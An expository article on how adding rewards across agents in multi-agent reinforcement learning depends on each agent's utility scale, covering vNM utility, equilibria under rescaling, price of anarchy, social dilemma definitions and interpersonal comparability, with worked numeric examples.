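# Adding up rewards across agents and the problem of comparing their utilities

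## Rewards, returns and utilities when several agents act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as traffic lights in a city, generators on a power grid or players in a game. Researchers routinely add the agents' rewards together, sometimes to train all the agents on the total and sometimes to report how well the group did. Adding rewards requires a common unit, and whether they have one depends on what they measure. Amounts of money can be added across people without trouble. Preferences are harder to add because the standard method of assigning numbers to them, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, lets whoever does the measuring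 choose the zero point and the unit for each person.

### Markov games

The usual model of several learners in one environment is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, define it for $n \geq 2$ agents with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R_i$ for each agent. At every time step, all the agents act at once. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions, and each agent then receives its own reward $r_{i,t}$. That reward depends on every agent's action, so an agent can act well and still earn little because of what the others did.

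A policy is an agent's rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each action. The return is the sum of one agent's rewards over an episode, which is one run of play from start to finish:

$$G_i = r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since both the transitions and the policies involve chance, an agent learns to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

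*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) has a one-agent example that shows how to calculate expected return. An agent stands in a corridor of three cells and tries to move right. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the agent stays where it is. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the expected return $V$ of always going right satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 0.976. From the leftmost cell it is about 0.857, because the agent needs at least one more step to reach the reward.

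The best policy is clear when there is one agent but may be unclear when there are several, depending on who receives which reward. In some games every agent receives the same reward, called a team reward, so that $R_1 = \dots = R_n$. Rădulescu and colleagues give urban traffic control, air traffic control and the scheduling of electricity generators as examples. Garrido-Merchán calls this the only setting in which the word "optimal" is unambiguous, since whatever raises one agent's expected return raises everyone's. In other games each agent has its own reward. These rewards may be exactly opposed, as in Go, or partly aligned, as in a market whose traders have different owners. A designer can turn a game with separate rewards into one with a team reward by adding them up. Researchers also use the sum of all the agents' returns, the collective return, to score the group. Both sums depend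 on the scale on which each agent's rewards happen to be expressed.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known game with separate rewards has one state, one step and two agents, each of which either cooperates or defects. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The row agent gets more by defecting in either case, and the same holds for the column agent, so both defect and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies at which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could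 gain 2 by switching to defection. A game in which individually best choices leave every agent worse off than mutual cooperation would is a social dilemma.

That argument used only the order of the four payoffs, so replacing 3 with 4.9 would not change it. But agents often randomise, and then the order is not enough. In Garrido-Merchán's worked example, the row agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column agent with probability 0.25. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives expected payoffs of 1.375 and 2.625 respectively. These averages depend on the gaps between the payoffs, so if the payoffs are to express what an agent prefers, the gaps must be meaningful as well as the order.

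### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Early in the twentieth century, a group of economists around Vilfredo Pareto doubted that the gaps between utilities could mean anything. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reconstructs their argument as saying that choices reveal only an order. If you take tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit your choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Frank Ramsey discovered in 1926, and von Neumann later rediscovered, that choices between gambles can give the gaps meaning.

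The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability $p$ and Amsterdam otherwise. If the two offers are equally attractive when $p = 3/4$, Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It must be 0.75 if Amsterdam's utility is set at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

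The method assumes that the person's preferences are consistent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern set out four axioms that consistent preferences must satisfy. Some textbooks count a rule for gambles within gambles as a fifth. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain the four axioms in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, using an apple, a banana and a piece of chocolate as examples.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. It is never without a view.
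- Transitivity: if the agent ranks the apple at least as high as the banana, and the banana at least as high as the chocolate, it ranks the apple at least as high as the chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers the apple to the banana also prefers a coin that pays apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin paying banana on heads and chocolate on tails, whatever the bias of the coin.
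- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the apple and the chocolate, some gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

People do violate these axioms. Maurice Allais introduced the best-known case in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, which uses amounts similar in pattern to his, many people would take \$2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of \$2,500, a 66% chance of \$2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, yet prefer a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400. If each gamble is a draw from 100 tickets, the two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay. Within each choice, those 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes, so independence requires the same answer both times. Continuity looks suspect when one of the outcomes is death, since few people would say they accept any chance of dying for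 \$10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people will cross a street to pick up a \$10 bill.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the theorem in two parts. First, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of $u$. That function is the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility. Second, $u$ is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that the functions representing the same preferences are exactly those of the form $au + b$, with $a$ greater than 0. The holiday example illustrates this freedom, since we could choose the numbers for Amsterdam and Cardiff, and the lotteries then determined the other numbers.

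Temperature scales work in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68, so "twice as hot" is true on one scale and false on the other. Comparisons of differences hold on both scales. The rise from 10 to 20 Celsius is double the rise from 20 to 25, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 18 and 9. A larger temperature reading may reflect only the choice of scale, and so may a utility of 500.

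Multiplying the holiday utilities by 2 and adding 7 does not change which option is preferred. Amsterdam goes from 0 to 7, Bangkok from 0.75 to 8.5, and Cardiff from 1 to 9. A lottery with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam was worth 0.8, more than Bangkok's 0.75. It is now worth $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 7 = 8.6$, still more than Bangkok's 8.5. With a 50% chance of Cardiff, the lottery was worth 0.5 and is now worth 8, less than Bangkok in both cases. In general, a lottery with probability $p$ of Cardiff goes from $p$ to $2p + 7$, and the break-even point stays at $p = 3/4$. Adding the constant has no effect on the comparison because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, so every option gains exactly 7.

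Adding a constant to a utility function can go wrong if an outcome is overlooked. *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, a forum post, gives vanilla a utility of 3 and chocolate a utility of 8, and considers a coin toss for chocolate or nothing. The toss has an expected utility of 4, so it beats vanilla. If 4 is added to both flavours, the toss seems to be worth half of 12, or 6, which loses to vanilla's 7. But "nothing" is also an outcome, and its utility must also increase, from 0 to 4. The toss is then worth 8 and still beats vanilla.

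Changing utilities in a way that preserves only their order can change which option has the higher expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, 4.4 to 4. The two sets of utilities therefore represent different preferences about risk.

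### When a return is a utility

For a return to serve as an agent's vNM utility, the agent must rank policies by expected return. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each policy open to agent $i$ gives a lottery over whole histories of play. If the agent's preferences over those lotteries satisfy the axioms, the vNM theorem gives a utility for every history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats such a utility, a function from trajectories to numbers, as an objective in its own right. The utility could be any function of the history, but a return must be a sum over steps in which each term depends only on that step.

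Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same extra step in front of any two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma$ that depends only on that step. When $\gamma$ is 1, an agent facing a fifty-fifty chance of two histories does not care which of them gets the extra step. If preferences satisfy all five axioms, each step can be given a reward such that the utility of a history equals the reward of its first step plus $\gamma$ times the utility of the rest. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) showed that preferences need only ignore the past to yield a reward plus a multiplier on the future, but that an undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

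Bowling and colleagues found that the reward function is unique up to a positive factor, with no constant to add. Adding 7 to a whole return is harmless, but adding 7 to every reward can change what the agent prefers unless all episodes have the same length. For example, an agent that receives −1 per step until it leaves a maze, with no discounting, gets a return of −4 for a 4-step route and −10 for a 10-step route. If 7 is added to each reward, the returns become 24 and 60, and the agent prefers the longer route.

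An agent that maximises expected return meets the ranking condition by construction, but the person whose wishes the reward is meant to express may not. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which chance first pays 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 1. Someone who dislikes variance strongly enough would want the agent to choose whichever number did not come up, so that the total is always 1. That policy gives up reward half the time, and no ranking by expected return would favour it. Other preferences cannot be expressed as a single number. If an outcome is so bad that no probability of it is acceptable, continuity fails, and Shakerinava and colleagues represent such preferences with a list of numbers compared in order of priority. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a scalar reward can encode only goals without incomparable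 or incommensurable values. Anyone who treats returns as utilities accepts these restrictions for each agent, even before adding rewards across agents.

### Three things a reward number may be

Nothing in the definition of a Markov game settles what $r_{i,t}$ stands for, and papers do not always say.

The reward may be a training signal, a number the designer picks because agents trained on it end up behaving as the designer wants. Bowling and colleagues treat this case separately. The preferences belong to the designer and the agent just receives a signal that reflects them, so the designer's preferences have to satisfy the axioms. The reward of 1 at the end of the corridor is a training signal in this sense. This doesn't settle whether a team reward also represents anyone else's preferences.

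A reward may record a physical quantity. Rădulescu and colleagues describe two commuters who each choose between a taxi and a train, and who split the fare if both choose the taxi. The taxi might cost 20 and take 10 minutes, and the train might cost 5 per person and take 30 minutes. Two train trips then total 10 in fares and 60 minutes of travel, while a shared taxi totals 20 in fares and 20 minutes. These totals are correct whatever the commuters prefer, and switching from minutes to seconds multiplies both commuters' times by the same 60. But the totals don't show which arrangement either commuter would prefer. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore give each commuter a separate utility function over cost and time, since one may be short of money and the other late for work.

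The number may instead represent an agent's preferences, as a vNM utility. In that case, somebody chose its $a$ and $b$ for that agent alone, because the lotteries that fixed the rest of the scale were offered only to that agent.

The 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be any of these. If it is three coins, the column agent's 3 and the row agent's 3 are the same amount of the same thing. If the payoffs are vNM utilities, one could multiply the column agent's by 2 and add 7, changing its 3, 5, 0 and 1 to 13, 17, 7 and 9. The column agent would still defect, and the new table would describe its preferences equally well.

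## How rescaling one agent's reward changes the sum

Rescaling the column agent's payoffs did not change how it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same holds in every game. Multiplying each agent's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant leaves its preferences unchanged, so no agent has a reason to act differently, even if the numbers differ between agents. But the rescaling can change which outcome has the largest sum.

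### Equilibria survive rescaling

Suppose agent $i$'s payoff changes from $u_i$ to $a_i u_i + b_i$, with $a_i > 0$. Hold the other agents' behaviour fixed, whether or not it is random, and let $x$ and $y$ be two actions open to agent $i$. The advantage of $x$ over $y$ in expected payoff is now

$$\bigl(a_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(x)] + b_i\bigr) - \bigl(a_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(y)] + b_i\bigr) = a_i\bigl(\mathbb{E}[u_i(x)] - \mathbb{E}[u_i(y)]\bigr).$$

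The constant cancels, and a positive factor cannot turn a gain into a loss. Agent $i$'s best responses, the choices that maximize its expected payoff given what the others do, therefore stay the same. The Nash equilibria also stay the same, because every agent plays a best response at a Nash equilibrium. The same argument holds in a Markov game, where $x$ and $y$ are whole policies and $u_i$ is the return.

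The same argument covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own recommended action. Traffic lights do roughly this for two drivers at a crossing. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having heard its recommendation, expects to gain by doing something else. That expected gain is again a difference between two of the agent's own payoffs, so rescaling multiplies it by $a_i$. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) gives this proof for Nash equilibria, correlated equilibria and coarse correlated equilibria, where an agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation.

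Rescaling rewards can change whether a set of strategies counts as an approximate equilibrium. If no agent could gain more than 0.1 by deviating, then multiplying agent $i$'s rewards by $a_i$ means that agent could gain at most $0.1\,a_i$. If a programmer stops training once every possible gain is below 0.1, multiplying one agent's rewards by 10 makes the stopping rule ten times stricter for that agent.

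Marris and colleagues also let $b_i$ depend on what the other agents do, since agent $i$ cannot affect that by switching its own action. These offsets preserve the equilibria but can change which outcomes the agent prefers, so we can't tell from the equilibria alone what agents want from each other. If we subtract 10 from the column agent's reward whenever the row agent cooperates, its 3 and 5 become −7 and −5, while its 0 and 1 stay the same. It still defects, but it now prefers mutual defection, at 1, to mutual cooperation, at −7, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

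In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer studied rules that convert each payoff separately, based only on its size, the agent who receives it and the combination of actions that led to it. They proved that any such rule that preserves the Nash equilibria of every game must multiply each agent's payoffs by a positive number and add an offset that depends at most on the other agents' actions. The same is true of rules that preserve best responses in every game.

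Cubing every payoff can change which action is better on average because, like the second set of umbrella utilities in the previous section, it preserves only the order of the payoffs. Suppose an opponent chooses left or right with equal probability. The first action pays 5 either way, and the second pays 0 against left and 9 against right. The first has the higher expected payoff, 5 to 4.5. After cubing, the second has a much higher expected payoff, 364.5 to 125.

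The proof starts from a game in which every agent gets the same payoff whatever happens. Every combination of strategies is an equilibrium of that game, so the rule cannot favor one of an agent's own actions over another. Tewolde and Conitzer then let an opponent mix evenly between two actions, as in the cubing example, and show that equally spaced payoffs must stay equally spaced after the change. An increasing function with that property is a straight line.

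The theorem concerns rules that work for every game. Two particular games can have the same equilibria even if neither is a rescaled version of the other. For instance, changing the payoffs of an action that no agent would ever choose doesn't affect the equilibria, provided the action stays bad enough. Tewolde and Conitzer also show that with three or more agents, it is computationally hard to decide whether two games have the same best responses. Checking whether one game is a rescaled version of the other is easier, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations and inequalities.

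### The Prisoner's Dilemma in other units

Now multiply the column agent's payoffs by $k$ and leave the row agent's alone. The sums are as follows.

| Outcome | Sum | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $3 + 3k$ | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Row cooperates, column defects | $5k$ | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Row defects, column cooperates | $5$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
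| Both defect | $1 + k$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |

In the original units, mutual cooperation has the largest sum. At $k = 1.5$ it ties with the outcome in which the column agent exploits the row agent, and above $k = 1.5$ that outcome has the largest sum. Below $k = 2/3$, the outcome in which the row agent exploits the column agent has the largest sum. Yet the column agent's preferences, including those between gambles, are the same for every positive $k$.

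The choice of $k$ matters in practice if a designer trains both agents on the sum. With $k = 2$, perfect training would make the row agent cooperate and the column agent defect. The row agent would then get 0, less than the 1 it gets when each agent maximizes its own reward. With $k = 1$, the same training would produce mutual cooperation. If the payoffs are vNM utilities, neither value of $k$ is more correct than the other.

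If the payoffs are coins, however, doubling the column agent's numbers means paying it twice as many coins. The total number of coins is then largest when the column agent exploits the row agent, and a designer who cares only about that total has no reason to object.

### Choosing units means choosing weights

The example generalises easily. With $n$ agents, the sum after rescaling is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i u_i + b_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i u_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i.$$

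The second term is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect which outcome comes first. The first term is the sum of the original utilities, each multiplied by its agent's scale factor. Any outcome that maximises some weighted sum with positive weights can therefore come first with a suitable choice of units. An outcome that is only slightly better for one agent than every alternative, and terrible for everyone else, will come first if that agent's scale factor is large enough.

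Rescaling one agent's reward cannot give every outcome the largest sum. Mutual defection never has the largest sum, because its total of $1 + k$ is less than mutual cooperation's $3 + 3k$ for every positive $k$. More generally, if one outcome is better than another for some agent and worse for none, it has the larger sum whatever units each agent's reward is measured in. We can therefore use the sum to rule out outcomes where someone could be made better off at nobody's expense, without any interpersonal comparison, that is, without weighing one agent's gain against another's.

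Some outcomes that pass this test still cannot have the highest sum for any value of $k$. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent a reward of 2 instead of 3. Each agent still prefers it to mutual defection and still gains by defecting, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation now sums to $2 + 2k$. If only one agent defects, the sum is $5$ or $5k$, depending on which agent it is. Since $2 + 2k$ is at least $5k$ only when $k$ is at most $2/3$, and at least $5$ only when $k$ is at least $1.5$, no value of $k$ gives mutual cooperation the highest sum.

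This is because both agents would rather toss a fair coin to decide who exploits whom. The coin toss gives each an expected payoff of 2.5 in the original units, and each prefers that to a payoff of 2 whatever units it uses. When there are finitely many outcomes, an outcome can have the highest sum under some choice of units exactly when no lottery over the outcomes would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Choosing among the outcomes that meet this condition requires weights, and the economist John Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum, discussed in the next section, also needs a source for its weights.

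### When a constant cancels and when it does not

The term $\sum b_i$ drops out because every outcome contains the same agents, but it doesn't drop out if the designer is also comparing groups of different sizes. Four agents with a return of 2 each total 8, and two agents with a return of 5 each total 10. Adding 3 to every agent's return changes the totals to 20 and 16, so the larger group now has the higher total. A designer who uses the collective return to decide how many robots to deploy would have to know what a return of zero means.

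Episode length raises a similar problem. Adding $c$ to every reward in an episode of $T$ steps adds

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = c\,\frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}$$

to the return when $\gamma$ is below 1, and simply $cT$ when it is 1. If the agents' actions affect $T$, this makes longer episodes more attractive when $c$ is positive and less attractive when $c$ is negative.

Suppose two agents must leave the maze from the previous section together, by either the 4-step or the 10-step route. Each gets −1 per step, with no discounting, so their returns sum to −8 on the short route and −20 on the long one. If we add $c$ to each of the second agent's rewards only, its return becomes $4(c - 1)$ on the short route and $10(c - 1)$ on the long one, so it prefers the long route when $c$ is above 1. The sums become $4(c - 2)$ and $10(c - 2)$, so the long route has the larger sum when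 $c$ is above 2. When $c$ is between 1 and 2, the second agent prefers the long route, but the short route still has the larger sum.

Unlike multiplying by $k$, adding a constant $c$ to the second agent's reward at each step until the agents leave the maze changes that agent's own preferences. If the second agent can block the exit, the equilibria may change as well. As with the ice creams, the mistake is to leave something out, in this case the steps after the exit. If the agent keeps receiving the constant forever after the exit, and $\gamma$ is below 1, the constant adds $c/(1 - \gamma)$ to every possible history and cancels again.

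There is a way of adding rewards during an episode that is safe. Programmers often want to give agents extra rewards for progress, because a single reward at the end of a long task is hard to learn from. In potential-based reward shaping, they assign a number $\phi(s)$ to each state $s$ and add $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ when play moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode, almost everything cancels:

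$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0).$$

If $\phi$ is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\phi(s_0)$ remains, and no agent can influence the starting state. Each agent's return therefore shifts by a constant, so the ranking of policies by the sum of returns stays the same, even if every agent has its own $\phi$. Abboud and Gal (2026) recount in *ARMS* that Ng and colleagues introduced the method for a single agent in 1999 and that Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that it preserves Nash equilibria.

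A constant reward of $c$ per step has the same form, with $\phi$ equal to $-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. But $\phi$ is then not zero at the end of the episode, so the leftover term $\gamma^T\phi(s_T)$ depends on when the episode ends.

Abboud and Gal prove a more permissive result for environments without chance. If the other agents' policies are fixed and a new reward function puts agent $i$'s possible trajectories in the same order as the old one, agent $i$ has the same best policies under both. Their result would allow cubing the returns, which Tewolde and Conitzer's theorem rules out. When nothing is random, an agent only has to identify its best trajectory, and the order is enough for that. In the cubing example the opponent chose at random, and when another agent randomises, the sizes of the gaps between returns matter too.

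### The price of anarchy

In economics and computer science, the price of anarchy is the usual measure of how much a group loses because its members pursue their own interests. It is the welfare of the best possible outcome divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, where welfare usually means the sum of the agents' payoffs. A ratio of 1 means that self-interest causes no loss, and traffic planners use the measure to design tolls that lower the ratio.

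Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give a two-player example in which tripling the first player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but moves the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8. A Prisoner's Dilemma has these ratios if each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, and a player who exploits the other gets 4 while the other gets 1. Before the tripling, the highest sum is 6, from mutual cooperation, and the equilibrium, mutual defection, sums to 4. After the tripling, mutual cooperation sums to 12, but the highest sum is 13, when the first player exploits the second, and the equilibrium sums to 8.

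The ratio in this game stays at 3/2 for any factor between 1/2 and 2. Outside that range it rises, approaching 2 for very large or very small factors. So an analyst could report that self-interest reduces achievable welfare by a third or by nearly half, depending on the units. Using the product of the two players' payoffs instead of the sum gives a ratio of 9/4 in both versions.

Theorists usually prove a bound on the price of anarchy for a whole class of games rather than computing it for each game. They usually use a technique called smoothness, which relies on an inequality comparing the sum of what the agents would get by deviating one at a time with the sums at two outcomes. Shilov and colleagues point out that the constants in this inequality also depend on each agent's units, so rescaling one agent's reward can change the bound as well as the price of anarchy itself.

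Because the price of anarchy is a ratio, it is also sensitive to offsets that don't affect which outcome is best. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which every driver must take the same access road before choosing between two routes, so the delay on that road doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the rest of the trip takes an average of 20 minutes in equilibrium and 15 minutes with the best routing. For costs, the price of anarchy is the equilibrium cost divided by the best cost, which here is 20/15, or about 1.33. Including a 45-minute access road lowers it to 65/60, or about 1.08, although drivers still lose the same five minutes on average.

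One remedy is to measure what each driver saves relative to the cost at which they would stay at home. Adding the access road then raises both costs equally, so the saving stays the same. The analyst must still decide whether one driver's saved minutes are comparable with another's. In a case study of the Zurich road network, Shilov and colleagues found that the same tolls can look substantially more or less efficient depending on which comparisons the analyst assumes.

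### Which social dilemmas survive

The previous section's definition of a social dilemma compares each agent's payoff only with other payoffs of the same agent, so rescaling cannot affect it. Some definitions in the literature also use the sum. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, divide the policies of a Markov game into cooperative and defecting ones and set three conditions:

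1. The sum of all agents' returns is larger when an agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do.
2. For each agent, there is some behaviour of the others against which it does better by defecting.
3. Every agent prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The second and third conditions hold in the Prisoner's Dilemma for every positive $k$, but the first holds only for $k$ between 2/3 and 1.5. At $k = 2$, if the row agent cooperates, the column agent lowers the sum from 10 to 9 by cooperating rather than defecting. The game is then no longer a social dilemma under this definition, although the only change is that one agent's utilities are expressed in smaller units.

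A requirement that each agent's cooperation makes every other agent better off could replace the first condition, and rescaling would not affect it. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets this requirement at every $k$, since the row agent always gains when the column agent cooperates. But the new condition is weaker. The original requires others to gain more than the cooperator gives up, and comparisons within a single agent's payoffs cannot establish that. When the column agent cooperates with a cooperator, it gives up 4 at $k = 2$ and 2 at $k = 1$, while the row agent gains 3 in both cases.

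In the experiments of Willis and colleagues, the first condition has a clear physical meaning. In two of their three environments, seven agents gather apples, and each apple gives the agent that collects it a reward of 1. The sum is the number of apples collected, and cooperation means behaviour that increases it. The researchers also fix every episode at 2,000 steps, so adding a constant to every reward would not change any comparison. The condition would be doubtful only if someone interpreted the result as being about how much each agent values its apples.

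### Scale as a training problem

In theory, multiplying every agent's rewards by the same positive number $s$ changes neither the equilibria nor the best outcome, since the sum is also multiplied by $s$. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, agents can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after a single defection. The threat works if their discount factor is at least $(T - R)/(T - P)$, where $T$ is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, $R$ for mutual cooperation and $P$ for mutual defection. With $T = 5$, $R = 3$ and $P = 1$, the threshold is 0.5, and multiplying all three payoffs by $s$ leaves it unchanged.

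Neural networks can still learn differently when their rewards are rescaled. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) took pairs of agents that already cooperated, kept training them with all rewards multiplied by a factor between 0.25 and 4, and recorded whether they stopped cooperating. They counted cooperation as lost only after five failed checks in a row, and ran every check with the original rewards.

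In an actor-critic network, one part, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, learns to predict returns. The two often share layers. Larger rewards give the critic larger numbers to predict and usually lead to larger corrections when its prediction is wrong. If those corrections also alter the shared layers, they can change how the agent acts. In their main comparison, Hao and colleagues tested a network where the critic's corrections reached the shared layers against one that blocked those corrections and one that had no critic.

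In a two-agent game of production and exchange, agents trained with the Adam optimiser and unblocked corrections lost cooperation in 2 of 60 runs at a scale of 0.25, 30 of 60 at a scale of 1, and all 60 at a scale of 4. Agents with blocked corrections lost it in at most 4 of 60 runs, and agents without a critic never lost it. In a small version of a game about cleaning a shared river, agents trained with plain gradient descent lost cooperation only with unblocked corrections at a scale of 4, in 11 of 20 runs.

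Hao and colleagues also swapped the optimisers. With plain gradient descent, no pair in the exchange game stopped cooperating at any scale, but with Adam, every pair in the river game did, including those without a critic. The effect of scale therefore depends on the optimiser and the game, and the study tested only two small environments. Still, the results show that agents can change their behaviour after rescaling even when their incentives have not changed.

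Programmers often deal with scale by normalising rewards, for example by dividing them by their standard deviation. If each agent learns from its own reward, dividing each agent's rewards by a fixed positive number does not change the equilibria. Adding the rewards first and then dividing the total by such a number does not change the best outcome either. But dividing each agent's rewards by their own standard deviation before adding them can change the best outcome, because the divisors act as weights. If the column agent's rewards have twice the standard deviation of the row agent's, each unit of the column agent's reward counts half as much in the sum. This method removes the arbitrary $k$, since doubling an agent's rewards also doubles their standard deviation, but it makes the weights depend on how much each agent's rewards varied under the policies in use when the programmer measured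 them.

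## What must be comparable before utilities can be added

Whether a sum of agents' rewards means anything depends on which changes to the numbers lose no information. Doubling one agent's numbers and leaving the other's alone loses no information if the rewards are vNM utilities, but it produces a miscount if they count apples. Social choice theory, the part of economics that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, classifies utilities by which changes lose no information. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, call a comparison of utilities meaningful only if it stays true after every such change.

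### Four levels of comparability

Amartya Sen brought this approach into social choice theory in 1970. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d’Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) sets out six cases, four of which matter here. In each, $u_i$ is agent $i$'s utility, and any number that multiplies it is positive.

- Ordinal level comparability: every agent's utility may pass through the same increasing function, so $u_i$ becomes $\phi(u_i)$. We can tell which of two agents is better off, but not how much either gains.
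- Cardinal utility without comparison: $u_i$ may become $a_i u_i + b_i$, with different numbers for each agent. We can compare one agent's gains with each other, but not with another agent's. The vNM theorem leaves exactly this freedom.
- Unit comparability: $u_i$ may become $a u_i + b_i$. The factor $a$ is common to all agents, but each still has its own zero point. We can say that one agent gains more than another loses, but not which of them is better off.
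- Full comparability: $u_i$ may become $a u_i + b$, with both numbers common to all agents. We can compare both levels and gains.

d'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that the in-between cases come up much in practice. They thought that a planner who can compare people at all would naturally have full comparability.

Engineers sometimes choose for themselves how much to treat as comparable. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 40 long-distance commuters drive through a town where 40 short-distance commuters join them, all heading to the same destination. If a minute of delay counts the same for everyone but utility levels are not comparable, it makes no difference which commuters get the fast road for the last stretch. If utility levels are comparable too, the planner may favour the long-distance commuters because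 they have already spent longer in traffic. But one could also say that they chose a bigger house over a shorter commute, so their delays are not comparable with anyone else's, and no measurement of the traffic would settle which description is right.

### Why a sum needs units and max-min needs levels

The max-min rule picks the outcome whose worst-off agent has the highest utility. Suppose two agents face plans A and B, and we change their utilities in various ways.

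| Utilities | Plan A | Plan B | Larger sum | Larger minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 4, 4 | 9, 0 | B (9 to 8) | A (4 to 0) |
| 10 added for the second agent | 4, 14 | 9, 10 | B (19 to 18) | B (9 to 4) |
| Second agent's doubled | 4, 8 | 9, 0 | A (12 to 9) | A (4 to 0) |
| Square root of every utility | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | A (4 to 3) | A (2 to 0) |

Adding 10 to the second agent's utilities does not change which plan has the larger sum, but it switches max-min's choice from A to B, because the first agent is now the worst-off under both plans. Taking square roots of all the utilities preserves the order of well-being, so max-min still picks A. But the plan with the larger sum changes from B to A, because the first agent's gain from B shrinks by more than the second agent's loss does.

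As the previous section showed, the constants $b_i$ cancel when we compare the sums for two outcomes. Under unit comparability the factor $a$ is the same for every agent, so it cannot change which sum is larger. The constants don't cancel under max-min, because to find the worst-off agent we must compare one agent's utility directly with another's.

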